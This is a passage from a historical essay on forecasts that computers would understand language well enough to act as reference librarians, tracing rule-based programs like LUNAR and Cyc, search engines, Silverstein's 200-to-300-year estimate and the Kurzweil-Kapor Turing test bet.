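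Licklider repeated a maxim that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. It fits computer hardware and networks well but language poorly. The RAND panels predicted automatic translators for the 1970s, 7 to 15 years ahead, and overestimated what would happen.

The year 2000 was also a goal that Licklider could help reach. From 1962 to 1964 he ran the Pentagon office that paid for much of America's advanced computing research. A date of this kind is a forecast of what people can achieve if they put in enough effort and money.

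Gordon and Helmer asked only the weapons panel for two sets of dates, one if current policy continued and another if the government launched a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, the panel thought a crash programme would at least halve the wait. They didn't ask the automation panel the same question about translation. Some of its members may have assumed steady or rising support, rather than the cuts that followed ALPAC's report, in which case part of their error was about politics. That probably wasn't the larger part, since the methods that eventually worked needed far more text and computing power than any budget could have bought in the 1970s.

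### What Simon and Minsky forecast

The most quoted forecasts of the period came from two founders of artificial intelligence, and both were much broader than anything on RAND's list. Herbert Simon, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, had already predicted with Allen Newell in a 1957 lecture that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, 30 years after that deadline.

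In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". "Any work" includes a reference librarian's, so this amounts to a forecast that a machine could do that job by 1985. Simon was writing about what would be technically possible, not predicting that machines would have replaced everyone by then. He argued that people would keep an economic advantage in some jobs, including services in which face-to-face contact is essential. He might well have expected libraries to still employ librarians in 1985 even if a machine could have done the job.

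Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, found that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate how much of it the best-known forecasts contained. The context of Simon's forecast changes what he was predicting, but his date was still wrong, because no machine in 1985 was technically capable of doing all of a librarian's work.

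Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in *Computation* (1967) that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, or between 1992 and 1997 if a generation is 25 to 30 years. He did not say what would count as a substantial solution. He added that few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines, so he presumably expected them to understand questions.

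In Life magazine in November 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach attributed a far more extreme forecast to Minsky. He quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being and be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. Minsky denied having said it. Darrach also reported that other researchers found the timetable optimistic, and that many of them suggested 15 years.

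The Life quotation seems best left out of any calculation of how wrong AI researchers were. Minsky disowned it, and it fits poorly with the forecast he had published three years earlier, in 1967, which allowed a generation. The 1967 forecast is a safer record of his view, and it also proved too early.

### What other researchers thought

Famous quotations are a poor guide to what a field believed, because people remember the boldest ones. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published a better guide in 1973. In the previous year, he had polled 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field on when a computer would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Of those who answered, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said later than that. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

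The median forecast in Michie's poll therefore lay between 1992 and 2022. Only about a quarter of these researchers expected human-level machines by 1992, seven years after Simon's date. The largest group expected them after 2022. The poll followed ALPAC and several more years of slow progress, so some respondents may have been more hopeful in 1965. But it is good evidence that by the early 1970s Simon's timetable was a minority view among the people best placed to judge it.

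The poll is less informative about language. Adult intelligence covers everything from conversation to crossing a road, and respondents had to give one answer for all of it. Someone who expected computers to answer library questions by 1985 but to need another century to learn plumbing would have had to choose the latest category. The RAND panel's 1990 date for a machine that could pass an IQ test does not contradict Michie's results, because passing a written test is a much smaller achievement than matching adult intelligence.

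To avoid this difficulty, Oscar Firschein and three colleagues used the Delphi method in 1973 to ask specialists in artificial intelligence when they expected each of several products to appear. Respondents could therefore be more optimistic about some abilities than others.

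## 1961 to 1995: programs built on hand-written rules and knowledge

By the time Firschein and his colleagues ran their survey in 1973, several programs could answer questions typed in English. Programmers had written every rule and dictionary entry by hand, and each program covered one small subject. The programs worked well enough within their subjects that a general question-answering machine seemed to need only more rules and entries.

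### BASEBALL and SHRDLU

*Baseball* (Green, Wolf and colleagues, 1961) described a program at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that answered questions about one year's games in the American League. It turned each question into a list of known and unknown items. "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" became Place = ?, Team = Red Sox, Month = July, Day = 7. The program then looked for a game that matched the known items and printed its place. Its dictionary gave "the", "did" and "play" no meaning, which was safe because every record described a game.

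Some questions took two searches. To answer "On how many days in July did eight teams play?", the program first listed and counted the teams that played on each day. It then found and counted the days with eight teams.

BASEBALL could not handle "and", "not" or "most", or a question with more than one clause. Green and colleagues called these restrictions temporary and expected no important difficulty in adding negatives and connectives. They also calculated that the program could already answer millions of meaningful questions. By 1965 Robert Simmons could survey fifteen working programs. He wrote in his abstract, reproduced on the programming-language history site HOPL, that those drawing on databases had passed initial research.

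Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written at MIT around 1970, controlled a simulated robot arm that moved blocks and pyramids on a table. It could follow instructions, explain what it had done and work out what "it" referred to. It also used facts about the table to interpret sentences. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that the pyramid now on the block should go into the box, or that the pyramid should go onto the block in the box. SHRDLU could choose between these meanings by checking where the pyramid was.

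Tennant (1980), in *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors*, describes a less flattering test of SHRDLU, in which Stanley Petrick combined constructions from its published dialogue into new sentences without adding any words or concepts. Winograd looked at the list and thought the program could handle few of them. Readers of the published dialogue could not have known this. Tennant also counted 42 papers on language processing at the main AI conference of 1977. Only four described any evaluation beyond a few successful examples, so forecasts based on such papers relied on selected successes.

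### One question through LUNAR

LUNAR was the main exception, because its developers published a success rate. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Solving the Problem of Meaning*, NASA approached William Woods in the summer of 1970 for a way to let geologists search its moon rock data without learning a computer language. Woods and his colleagues built the program at Bolt Beranek and Newman, where Licklider had planned his library of the future. LUNAR had a dictionary of about 3,500 words and a table of 13,000 chemical analyses.

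Woods (1978), in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, follows one question through the program: "What is the average modal plagioclase concentration for lunar samples that contain rubidium?" Plagioclase is a mineral, and its modal concentration is its share of the whole rock. Slightly simplified, the steps are:

1. The parser uses a general grammar of English to build a tree. "Is" is the main verb, everything from "the average" onwards is its subject, and "that contain rubidium" belongs to "samples".
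2. "What is" matches a rule that produces a command to print something. The subject has to supply the something.
3. "Average" matches a rule that needs a set of numbers.
4. "Modal plagioclase concentration" matches a rule that fetches lines from the table of analyses. The dictionary supplies the database's code for the mineral, PLAG. If the question had mentioned no samples, this rule would have assumed all of them.
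5. "Lunar samples" becomes the database's list of samples, and "that contain rubidium" becomes a test on each one, with the code RB.
6. The program joins these pieces into a database query and runs it:

```
PRINTOUT the AVERAGE of
    DATALINE (X, OVERALL, PLAG)
    for every X in SAMPLES such that CONTAIN (X, RB)
```

LUNAR normally read a plural without an article, such as "samples", as "every", which would have made it repeat the calculation for each sample. If two samples contained rubidium, one with plagioclase readings of 20 and 30 percent and the other with a single reading of 40, the program would have printed two averages, 25 and 40. The geologist wanted a single average, 30, so another rule pooled the readings before the program took the average.

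In 1971 the developers demonstrated LUNAR to geologists at the Second Lunar Science Conference. It answered 78 percent of 111 requests correctly. Clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary, caused 12 percent to fail, and serious problems with parsing or interpretation caused the other 10 percent. Reference staff in Hernon and McClure's later test answered 62 percent of their questions correctly, so a reader comparing the two results could easily have concluded that machines were nearly ready to answer questions at a reference desk.

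But the test was easier than work at a reference desk. The developers left out comparisons, which LUNAR could not yet handle, and questions that the database could not answer. Tennant adds that an assistant typed the questions, which removed spelling and punctuation problems. In the program's favour, the geologists were not told how to phrase their questions. But LUNAR did much worse with people who were not geologists, according to Vice's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI*, and Woods acknowledged that it was never fully tested in real use. Even so, a headline in the trade paper Computerworld, preserved in the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *April 4, 1973*, suggested that this "Lunar" step might be a leap for natural language.

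### Why success in small domains did not spread

A small domain hides much, but not all, of the ambiguity in language, because most of a sentence's possible meanings make no sense there. Green and colleagues knew of five meanings for "Did the Red Sox win most of their games in July?" For example, it could mean "Did they win more than half of their July games?" or "Did most of their wins that season come in July?" The team considered the general problem largely unsolved.

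Sentences become more ambiguous as prepositional phrases are added. In "I saw the man in the park with a telescope", one of Woods's examples, "with a telescope" can modify "saw", "the man" or "the park", and "in the park" can modify "saw" or "the man". If the links between phrases and the words they modify may not cross, the sentence has five readings. A third prepositional phrase raises the number to 14, and a fourth to 42.

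People usually use world knowledge to choose among the readings, as Bar-Hillel had argued with his toy box example. LUNAR's developers could supply a little of that knowledge, such as the fact that geologists analyse rocks for elements. They could also take shortcuts that worked because the subject was narrow. PLANES, a University of Illinois program that answered questions about aircraft records, took "perform" to refer to maintenance, its most frequent meaning there. This worked for a question about how many maintenances crews had performed, but Tennant shows that it failed for "How many flights did plane 3 perform in May". Library visitors can ask about maintenance, flights, plays and surgery in the same hour, so such a shortcut would fail much more often in a library.

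The rules also interfered with one another. In LUNAR, many rules checked whether the main word of a phrase named, say, a mineral. When Woods's team added phrases joined by "and", the grammar treated "and" as the main word, and the checks stopped working. To handle "the average concentration of silicon over the breccias" (breccias are a type of rock), the team let "over" attach to "concentration", but this also allowed nonsense such as "the concentration of silicon over S10046", where S10046 is a single sample. Woods thought this did little harm in short questions, but in longer ones the parser could mistake a nonsensical phrase for part of a sensible sentence.

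A hundred rules make 4,950 pairs that might interact, and a thousand make 499,500. Programmers can't test them all, and users run into failures the programmers missed. LADDER, a program for questions about ships, accepted "What is the distance between PECOS and Honolulu" but rejected the same question with the two names reversed.

### Taube and Dreyfus

Some critics thought that adding more rules would not be enough. Mortimer Taube, a librarian who had developed a widely used method of indexing documents, published *Computers and Common Sense* in 1961. He argued that computers can perform only formal operations, which depend on the shapes of symbols and not on their meanings. Whether two sentences mean the same thing is not a formal matter, so he concluded that computers could not translate. He also complained that researchers wrote about machines nobody had built as if they were nearly finished.

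One reply is that a formal procedure can correctly answer a question that is not itself formal. BASEBALL only matched symbols, but it could still give the right city for July 7. Taube could have answered that people had set up the match between the symbols and the games, which was true of every program in this period. But his argument doesn't show how good such a match can become. Modern translation software is formal in exactly his sense and still translates, so his conclusion about translation was wrong. His complaint about the researchers' writing was fair, as Tennant's count of conference papers suggests.

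Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, made a more detailed case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for RAND. He wrote that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had produced quick early results and then slowed down. Researchers treated the early results as progress towards human intelligence. Dreyfus replied that by this standard a man who climbs a tree has made progress towards the moon. He argued that people notice what matters in a situation without going through every possibility, and that they can tolerate an ambiguous sentence without first listing its precise meanings. The programs of the day worked through explicit possibilities and could do neither.

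Seymour Papert of MIT answered in a 1968 memo that Dreyfus had misunderstood the programs and mistaken unsolved problems for permanent limits. Other researchers pointed out that Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and that an MIT program beat him in 1967. The loss was embarrassing, but his remark was about the programs of 1965, and winning a game with fixed rules is weak evidence that a program can understand ambiguous English.

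Dreyfus's objections to programs made of explicit rules fit the next thirty years quite well. Muehlhauser (2016) calls his critique the most substantive of the early years and guesses that he would have found it persuasive at the time, though he isn't confident. Papert also had a point, because Dreyfus's evidence, like Bar-Hillel's, concerned only the methods then in use.

### Hendrix's forecast for the 1980s

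By 1980 companies were starting to sell programs like LUNAR. Gary Hendrix of SRI International, a research institute in California, predicted that natural-language systems were likely to be in widespread use by the end of the decade. Hendrix, in *Future Prospects for Computational Linguistics*, based this on three trends:

- An engineering discipline was emerging within the field. A program called ROBOT was already on sale for questioning company databases, and Hendrix expected a rival within two or three years.
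- Computers were getting cheaper and more personal. Their new owners would know less about computing, so demand for easier ways to use them would grow.
- Researchers were moving from grammar and literal meaning to the goals and beliefs behind what people say.

Hendrix wrote that every system so far had at least one of three faults: it interpreted sentences literally, assumed that users shared its knowledge and beliefs, or ignored their plans and goals. A librarian who did any of these things would conduct a poor reference interview. Hendrix expected programs that reasoned about the user's mind to have little commercial value for some time, because they needed too much computing power. He therefore expected widespread use of systems that answered literal questions about databases, which would understand language much less well than a reference librarian.

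He also tried to make the forecast come true. In 1982 he founded Symantec, whose database program Q&A accepted requests in typed English from 1985. But by 1990 most people used computers through commands, menus and, increasingly, a mouse. Hendrix was right that cheap computers would create demand for something easier, but menus met much of that demand at lower cost and showed users what they could ask for. The forecast failed on an ordinary reading of "widespread", though the word is vague enough to leave some room for argument.

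### The 1984 panel on an "AI winter"

Much of the money for AI in the early 1980s went to rule-based expert systems. Digital Equipment Corporation used one, R1, to configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Some researchers worried that such successes were raising hopes the field could not meet. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel on this concern at the American AI association's 1984 conference.

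Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for the next five years. In this scenario, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme would collapse, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and every start-up would fail, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would pay for AI. Some people already called this an "AI Winter". McDermott didn't think this scenario, or even a milder version, was very likely.

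Roger Schank, who worked on language understanding at Yale, cited one of his own forecasts as a warning. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience, and added that fifty might not be enough. He also feared that companies with poorly trained AI groups would be disappointed and turn the government against the field.

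Others disagreed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built R1, thought customers who expected too much would become better informed and keep paying. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, expected many failures and a shakeout among companies, but enough successes to sustain government funding. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State predicted an "AI dusk". He rejected the comparison with machine translation, which he thought had rested on too few ideas.

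A milder version of the winter did arrive. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, the Pentagon cut back its programme soon afterwards, and the Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 far short of its aims. But companies kept using expert systems, often under other names. Ohlander correctly predicted the shakeout but was too hopeful about funding. The panel is evidence that AI researchers don't always overpromise, since several panellists did the opposite in public while funding was still rising.

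### Cyc

Douglas Lenat instead concluded from the failures that if programs broke down because they lacked world knowledge, someone should write that knowledge down. He and Mary Shepherd began doing so in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium of American computer companies in Austin, Texas. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) laid out a plan to spend a decade recording both the facts in an encyclopedia and the common sense that its writers assume readers already have, such as the knowledge that an object can't be in two places at once.

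Without such facts, expert systems were brittle, meaning they failed on problems their builders had not foreseen. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper on the project, gives the example of software for skin diseases. Its rules are useless outside medicine, and they don't include the fact that inanimate objects don't get diseases.

At first Cyc stored its knowledge in frames. A frame is a record for one concept, with labelled slots for its properties and its relations to other concepts. For example, the frame for patients recorded that they are people who receive a service and usually have a health problem.

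Even simple facts took work to encode. For an article on grebes, which are water birds, the team had to decide what it meant for grebes to have small wings. They found six possibilities, including short in absolute terms, short for a water bird, and short compared with the grebe's other parts. The article meant that the wings were small relative to the body for a water bird. The team made a separate kind of slot for each meaning.

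Lenat and colleagues gave a worked example of how general knowledge could repair a specialist's rule. A medical expert enters the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, the patient has x. Cyc then finds exceptions:

1. It asks what the terms mean. The expert indicates that asking in an interview is a kind of querying.
2. Cyc's frames record that querying is a kind of two-way communication, in which one person sends a message and the other replies.
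3. The frame for communicating has two constraints: the listener must be able to understand the message, and the speaker must want to convey it. Another frame adds that people must remember accurately.
4. Cyc has no list of ways in which an interview can go wrong, but it has a general definition of how actions fail, which is that one of their constraints does not hold.
5. It therefore negates each constraint and gets six exceptions. The patient may have misunderstood the question, may not want to tell the truth, or may have forgotten. The other three concern the doctor.

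The expert typed none of these exceptions. A librarian makes similar allowances when a visitor's first question seems odd.

The team later replaced frames with a language closer to formal logic. One of Cyc's rules, quoted by Cognitive World, is that if you own something, you own all its parts. Given that Ann owns a bicycle and that the bicycle has a bell, Cyc can infer that Ann owns the bell, so nobody has to enter a separate fact for every part of everything she owns.

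Lenat expected that after about ten years Cyc would know enough to learn mostly by reading. It was supposed to understand an encyclopedia and a newspaper by 1994. Lenat (1995) later wrote that language understanding and machine learning were to take over the collection of knowledge from the mid-1990s. He also wrote that he and Shepherd had known from the start that they had "little chance of success". If he remembered correctly, 1994 was the date in a plan he thought would probably fail, and it would be unfair to treat it as his median forecast.

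A 1986 Time-Life book gave Lenat's estimate that building Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 1995 the team had written about a million statements in roughly 100 person-years. The two counts may not be quite comparable, but the writing seems to have gone faster than he expected. He was more wrong about what the knowledge would make possible. The Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited in 1994 with a long list of everyday questions. He saw Cyc find photographs by reasoning about their captions, but it could not answer most of his questions or read a newspaper unaided.

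Reading did not take over from hand-coding later either. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), from the company that inherited the project, describes 35 years of "painstakingly" formalising tens of millions of rules. By then, Cyc was at least 27 years late in producing a machine that could read for itself. It did find practical uses, such as at the Cleveland Clinic, where it helped medical researchers query patient records in English and checked its interpretation with them. That is closer to a reference interview than anything LUNAR did, but it covered only one hospital's data.

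### Expert systems at the reference desk

Librarians built expert systems too. Richardson's 1989 review covers about half a dozen, most of which recommended sources and left the user to find the answer:

| System | Where | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| PLEXUS | University of London | gardening: publications, organisations, databases and experts |
| POINTER | State University of New York at Buffalo | about 50 sources on US government documents |
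| Answerman | National Agricultural Library | 31 reference works |
| General reference system | Drexel University | 144 common sources |

POINTER used menus to ask whether users had a government document number and, if they didn't, whether they wanted a title, a numbered document, a subject or a map. If it couldn't help, users could leave a request for the staff. Answerman could give the exact page of a reference work, but users had to know already whether they needed a dictionary or an encyclopedia.

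PLEXUS, which ran from February 1986 and covered only gardening, came closest to a reference interview. It first collected details about the user, including their experience, where they lived, and whom they had already asked for advice. Then it prompted them to describe their problem in their own words. It filled in a frame from the reply and searched its database once it had enough information. Its developers needed about 10,000 lines of code to do this.

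Richardson found that the systems had crude or untested models of their users and tended to treat all users as alike. They handled little English, covered few sources and used simple rules. He compared them to idiots savants. No published study had tested whether any of them worked. He wanted researchers to find out whether a system improved on "the half-right reference service we already have" and to compare its answers with a librarian's, perhaps in a kind of Turing test.

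He proposed an agenda of seven questions for the next five to ten years. Two were especially hard, namely what the system should know and whether librarians could explain how they choose a source. He was confident that the work would be worthwhile, but did not predict when a machine would match a librarian. The more sceptical writer in C&RL News wrote that even a small expert system, with between 50 and a few hundred rules, started at $25,000. A system for simple factual questions would take an experienced programmer at least ten hours a week for a year, plus three to five hours a week from a librarian, and someone would then have to keep it up to date.

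Few libraries could afford that for a program that covered a few dozen books, and some developers were already turning to a different task, writing search queries for online databases. At a conference in 1988, the company Tome Associates demonstrated a descendant of PLEXUS that did this.

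## 1995 to 2011: search engines, and a forecast of 200 to 300 years

In October 1995, MIT held a symposium to mark fifty years since the engineer Vannevar Bush imagined a desk containing a scholar's whole library. In a talk recorded by MIT (1995), the computer scientist Michael Lesk predicted that researchers would achieve Bush's goal by 2015 and fit a million books into a desk, "at least virtually". His forecast was about storing and finding documents, and it was roughly right. Within a few years, people could find a useful web page by typing two or three words into a search engine, although the software did not understand the words.

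### How search worked without understanding

Early search engines ranked pages mainly by counting words. Feldman (2000) explained the method to professional searchers in *The Answer Machine*. The engine counts how often each search term appears on a page, gives extra weight to terms that are rare in the whole collection, and adds up the results.

Suppose someone searches for "rat repellent" in a collection of 1,000 pages, of which 100 contain "rat" and 10 contain "repellent". A common weighting divides the total number of pages by the number containing the term and takes the logarithm (base 10), which gives 1 for "rat" and 2 for "repellent". A page with "rat" three times and "repellent" once scores 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. A page with "rat" once and "repellent" three times scores 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 7, so it ranks higher. But a page about keeping rodents out of stored grain scores zero if it uses neither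 word, even if it is what the person needs.

Using several search terms resolves some ambiguity. A page about finance may contain "bank" many times, but it probably won't contain "river" or "erosion", so a search for all three words ranks it low. Feldman warned that the remaining errors could look very stupid, because no person would make them.

Google's founders used links to judge which of a thousand matching pages was worth reading, because word counts don't show this. Their method, PageRank, treats a link as a recommendation and gives more weight to recommendations from highly ranked pages. In a simplified version, each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, and its own score is the total it receives.

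For example, suppose the web consists of a newspaper, a gardening club and a museum. The newspaper links to both of the others, the club links to the museum, and the museum links to the newspaper. If the scores must add up to 1, the newspaper and the museum get 0.4 each and the club gets 0.2. The newspaper and the club have one incoming link each, but the newspaper scores higher because it receives the museum's whole 0.4, while the club receives only half of the newspaper's 0.4. Google's full formula also gives every page a small fixed amount.

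In *Craig Silverstein answers your Google questions*, Silverstein said in 2002 that Google's rankings depended entirely on how sites linked to each other. This was a simplification, since pages also had to match the search terms. A post on ibiblio, a digital archive at the University of North Carolina, similarly argued that Google succeeded by collecting the human judgments expressed in links and used little artificial intelligence. Librarians also rely mostly on a source's standing, so PageRank automated part of their work.

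### Why understanding looked less necessary and further off

By 2004 some people thought the contest between librarians and search engines was over. The blog post *Google Won* (2004) took its title from *Search For Tomorrow* (Achenbach, 2004), a Washington Post article in which the Berkeley professor Peter Lyman described a "culture war" between librarians and computer scientists. Achenbach was less triumphant about the technology, writing that the web did not understand itself, because few pages had labels recording who wrote them, when and why.

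In December 2007, *The Future of Google Search and Natural Language Queries*, a post by eldavojohn (2007) on the technology site Slashdot, quoted an interview with Peter Norvig, Google's director of search quality. Norvig thought it was important to map words onto the concepts users had in mind, but did not think typing a question instead of keywords was "a big advance". He said Google worked mostly on words and phrases and was not concentrating on sentences.

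When Slashdot's readers searched for "Why did World War I start", they found an article on the causes of the war, and "What does a duck eat" brought up a page about ducks' diets. This supports Norvig's view, since somebody had usually written a page that matched the words of a common question. But when readers asked how tall Mount Hood was, one result gave 11,249 feet and another 11,239, and they had to decide which to believe.

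Less common questions were harder. Google's Amit Singhal, quoted in eWeek's *Google Search Future Channels 'Star Trek' Computer*, wanted to ask when to sow seeds in India given that the monsoon had come early. Search engines could not yet answer that question, which depends on the crop, the place and that year's weather, and perhaps no single page combines them.

Search engines therefore made language understanding seem less urgent, because keywords were good enough for many purposes. They also made it seem further off, because the most successful company in the field had avoided the problem instead of solving it, so its success was not evidence of progress towards a machine librarian. In *Google looks to see off rivals* (Hermida, 2004), Silverstein said that the ideal was to search as a person would, but that "we have no idea how to get there".

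### Silverstein's forecast

Silverstein, Google's first employee, was its 31-year-old technology director when he gave his best-known forecast in an interview with the news site CNET. MediaPost's *Google's Man Behind the Curtain* linked to the interview on 11 May 2004, and Language Log quoted it at length later that month.

The interviewer asked Silverstein about his ideas for the ideal search engine, one of which was a computer as smart as a reference librarian. Silverstein pointed out that librarians used Google themselves, but added "some element of intelligence" that the computer could not supply. He wanted computers to use what people told them to get better results, which is roughly what a reference interview is for.

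Asked when this would happen, he called understanding language "kind of the last frontier in artificial intelligence". He said that once computers had crossed it, talking to one would be like talking to a librarian, because it would know as much as a librarian does about the world and the person asking. He thought even a fully intelligent computer might still have trouble with emotions and other "nonfactual information".

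He said his usual estimate was 200 to 300 years, probably closer to 300. If it turned out to be closer to 200, he joked, he would be dead and nobody could contradict him. He added that artificial intelligence researchers in the 1960s had expected to solve all these problems by now, and that "we are basically not very much closer" to understanding language.

That last remark fits the best-known forecasts, such as Simon's for 1985 and Minsky's for the 1990s. It is less fair to the field as a whole, because the largest group in Michie's 1972 poll expected human-level machines to take more than 50 years. The failures of the 1960s were a good reason to distrust short forecasts, but they gave no reason to expect the work to take another 300 years rather than another 30.

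### How seriously he meant it

Silverstein gave versions of this forecast for at least three years:

| Date | Occasion | What computers would do | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2003 | Supernova conference, Washington | search as well as people do | 200 years |
| March 2004 | Search Engine Strategies conference, New York | serve as "search pets" that understand emotions | some hundreds of years |
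| May 2004 | CNET interview | match a reference librarian | 200 to 300 years |
| October 2006 (probably) | University of North Carolina | search as well as a local reference library | about 300 years |

The wording of some of these versions is uncertain. The 2003 version comes from *Industry Perspective* (Doctorow, 2003), which Doctorow calls an impressionistic transcript. The last comes from the ibiblio post, which probably reports the talk recorded in UNC Health Sciences Library's *Organizing the World's Information*. The forecast grew from 200 years in 2003 to about 300 in the last version, even though three years had passed.

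The New York version is the best evidence that he was joking. Battelle, in *Silverstein Hits the Bong, Orlowski Hits the Roof*, quotes a report that Silverstein imagined genetically engineered pets that could answer questions such as "What did Bob mean when he said that?" He said people would still search for facts, but the facts would probably be in a brain implant. The 2003 and 2006 versions both concern ordinary searching, which suggests that the 200 to 300 years was not a forecast for the pets. That reading is still possible, because the CNET interviewer had asked about the pets too.

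Silverstein probably believed that a machine librarian was far beyond anything he could plan for, and chose the number partly for effect. "I typically say" suggests that he was repeating a practised line rather than reporting a calculation. He also had less reason than Dostert to sound hopeful, since Google was already succeeding without machines that understood language and didn't need a grant to build them. But if he had no idea how to reach the goal, his forecast should have been wide as well as late. He could not rule out that someone would find a method within 20 years, yet his range excluded that possibility.

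The forecast spread mostly as a curiosity. Joscelyne's *Only 300 years before intelligent searching* reprinted it for the translation industry with almost no comment. The linguist Mark Liberman replied on Language Log on 27 May 2004. He noted that Silverstein agreed with nearly everyone, including Minsky, that artificial intelligence was doing badly, but had gone further by giving a number.

Liberman then recalled Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is probably wrong. Silverstein was neither elderly nor a scientist, so Liberman proposed a new rule for bright young technologists who predict that something will not appear for two or three centuries, and left a blank for how likely they are to be right. He also applied a programmers' joke, which he attributed to Brian Kernighan, that you should double any time estimate and switch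 to the next larger unit. By that rule, 200 to 300 years becomes 400 to 600 decades, or 4,000 to 6,000 years. Liberman gave no date of his own. More seriously, he argued that predictions about culture seem absurd over thousands of years, and perhaps even over centuries.

The ibiblio page also contains a more optimistic opinion. The writer described a Spanish translation in which a boat passed through a door lock instead of a canal lock, and suggested that statistics about which words occur together could be used to pick the right meaning. This was only a sketch, but it was closer than Silverstein's forecast to the eventual solution.

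### Feldman's five years

Feldman had been far more hopeful in January 2000. She expected information systems to change dramatically within five years, "perhaps sooner". They would find answers instead of documents, learn from their users and interact with them. She wrote that most of the technologies for her "Answer Machine" were already in development.

She wanted programs to extract facts from documents and store them with their context. A list of words cannot distinguish "Jim owes Fred" from "Fred owes Jim", so the programs would record who did what to whom, and when. They could then answer "When was the Wye River Accord signed?" with "October 1998".

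Her sample questions were much harder than that. One was where to find a warm, scenic and uncrowded place near an ocean for a January holiday costing no more than $600 per person. Another was how many widgets Zambia would make in each of the next five years, to be answered with only the numbers and within half an hour, the same time limit Taylor's engineer had.

Feldman ended with two office scenes. In 1999 an employee called Dennis gets 467 documents from a search about competitors. He runs out of time at number 322 and misses the important one, number 463. In 2009 a computer called Alvin does the same job. Before starting, it asks whether to include products outside the company's category, when the report is due and what format to use. It later mentions a new competitor that its boss had not asked about.

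Alvin conducts a reasonable reference interview, and nothing like it was on sale in 2005 or 2009. Search engines answered some simple factual questions by then, so Feldman was partly right about the easiest part of her forecast. She was also right that existing systems handled only the middle of the process. They matched a query to documents but did not help people express what they needed. She wrongly assumed that once the separate technologies existed, the main difficulty would be choosing and combining them.

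### The Kurzweil-Kapor bet

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. They set out their arguments in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), on the website of Long Bets, a project of the Long Now Foundation. The $20,000 stake goes to the winner's chosen charity.

Kurzweil argued mainly from trends. He expected ordinary chips to match the brain's processing power before 2020, and brain scanning to reveal in well under thirty years how the brain works. He thought a machine built on the same principles could then educate itself by reading all human literature. Kapor replied that people learn mostly from experience, and that much of what they know about bodies, places and feelings is not in any book. He concluded that a judge could expose the machine by asking it about being human.

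Language models did learn from huge amounts of text, as Kurzweil expected, but their developers did not have to reverse engineer the brain first. The models have also picked up more everyday knowledge from text than Kapor thought it contained. That doesn't settle the bet, because its conditions are strict. According to *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), which gives the rules, a trial works as follows:

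1. Three judges exchange typed messages with one computer and three people. Each judge spends two hours with each of the four, making 24 hours of interviews in all.
2. The computer and the people may invent their life histories.
3. Each judge decides whether each of the four is human. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is.
4. Each judge also ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

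In this invented example, the computer meets the ranking condition because its median is higher than those of Ben and Cara:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Ann | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cara | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This condition is demanding because the computer would fail fairly often even if the judges couldn't tell it from the people and ranked all four at random. The rules are much more precise than most forecasts in this history, but they leave some details to a committee. They also require at least three trials without setting how many the computer must pass.

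The bet still appears to be open in December 2026. Kurzweil declined to claim victory in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was widely reported to have passed the Turing test, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). GPT-4.5's success in a 2025 test doesn't settle the bet either, because the conversations lasted five minutes. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether language models have passed the Turing test at all.

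Forecasters have tended to favour Kurzweil. Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and by October 2025 their combined estimate was 85 percent. By July 2025, traders in Manifold's prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him a 60 percent chance. The market pays out only if the Long Now Foundation announces a winner, which may explain part of the difference.

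Kurzweil still gives 2029 as his date in RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026). He recalls that after he first named it in 1999, Stanford held a conference to discuss it, where about a thousand attendees estimated 100 years. If he remembers this correctly, Silverstein's forecast was extreme even at a time when many others expected to wait a century.

As with Turing's own game, a pass would not meet the librarian standard.

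### Watson

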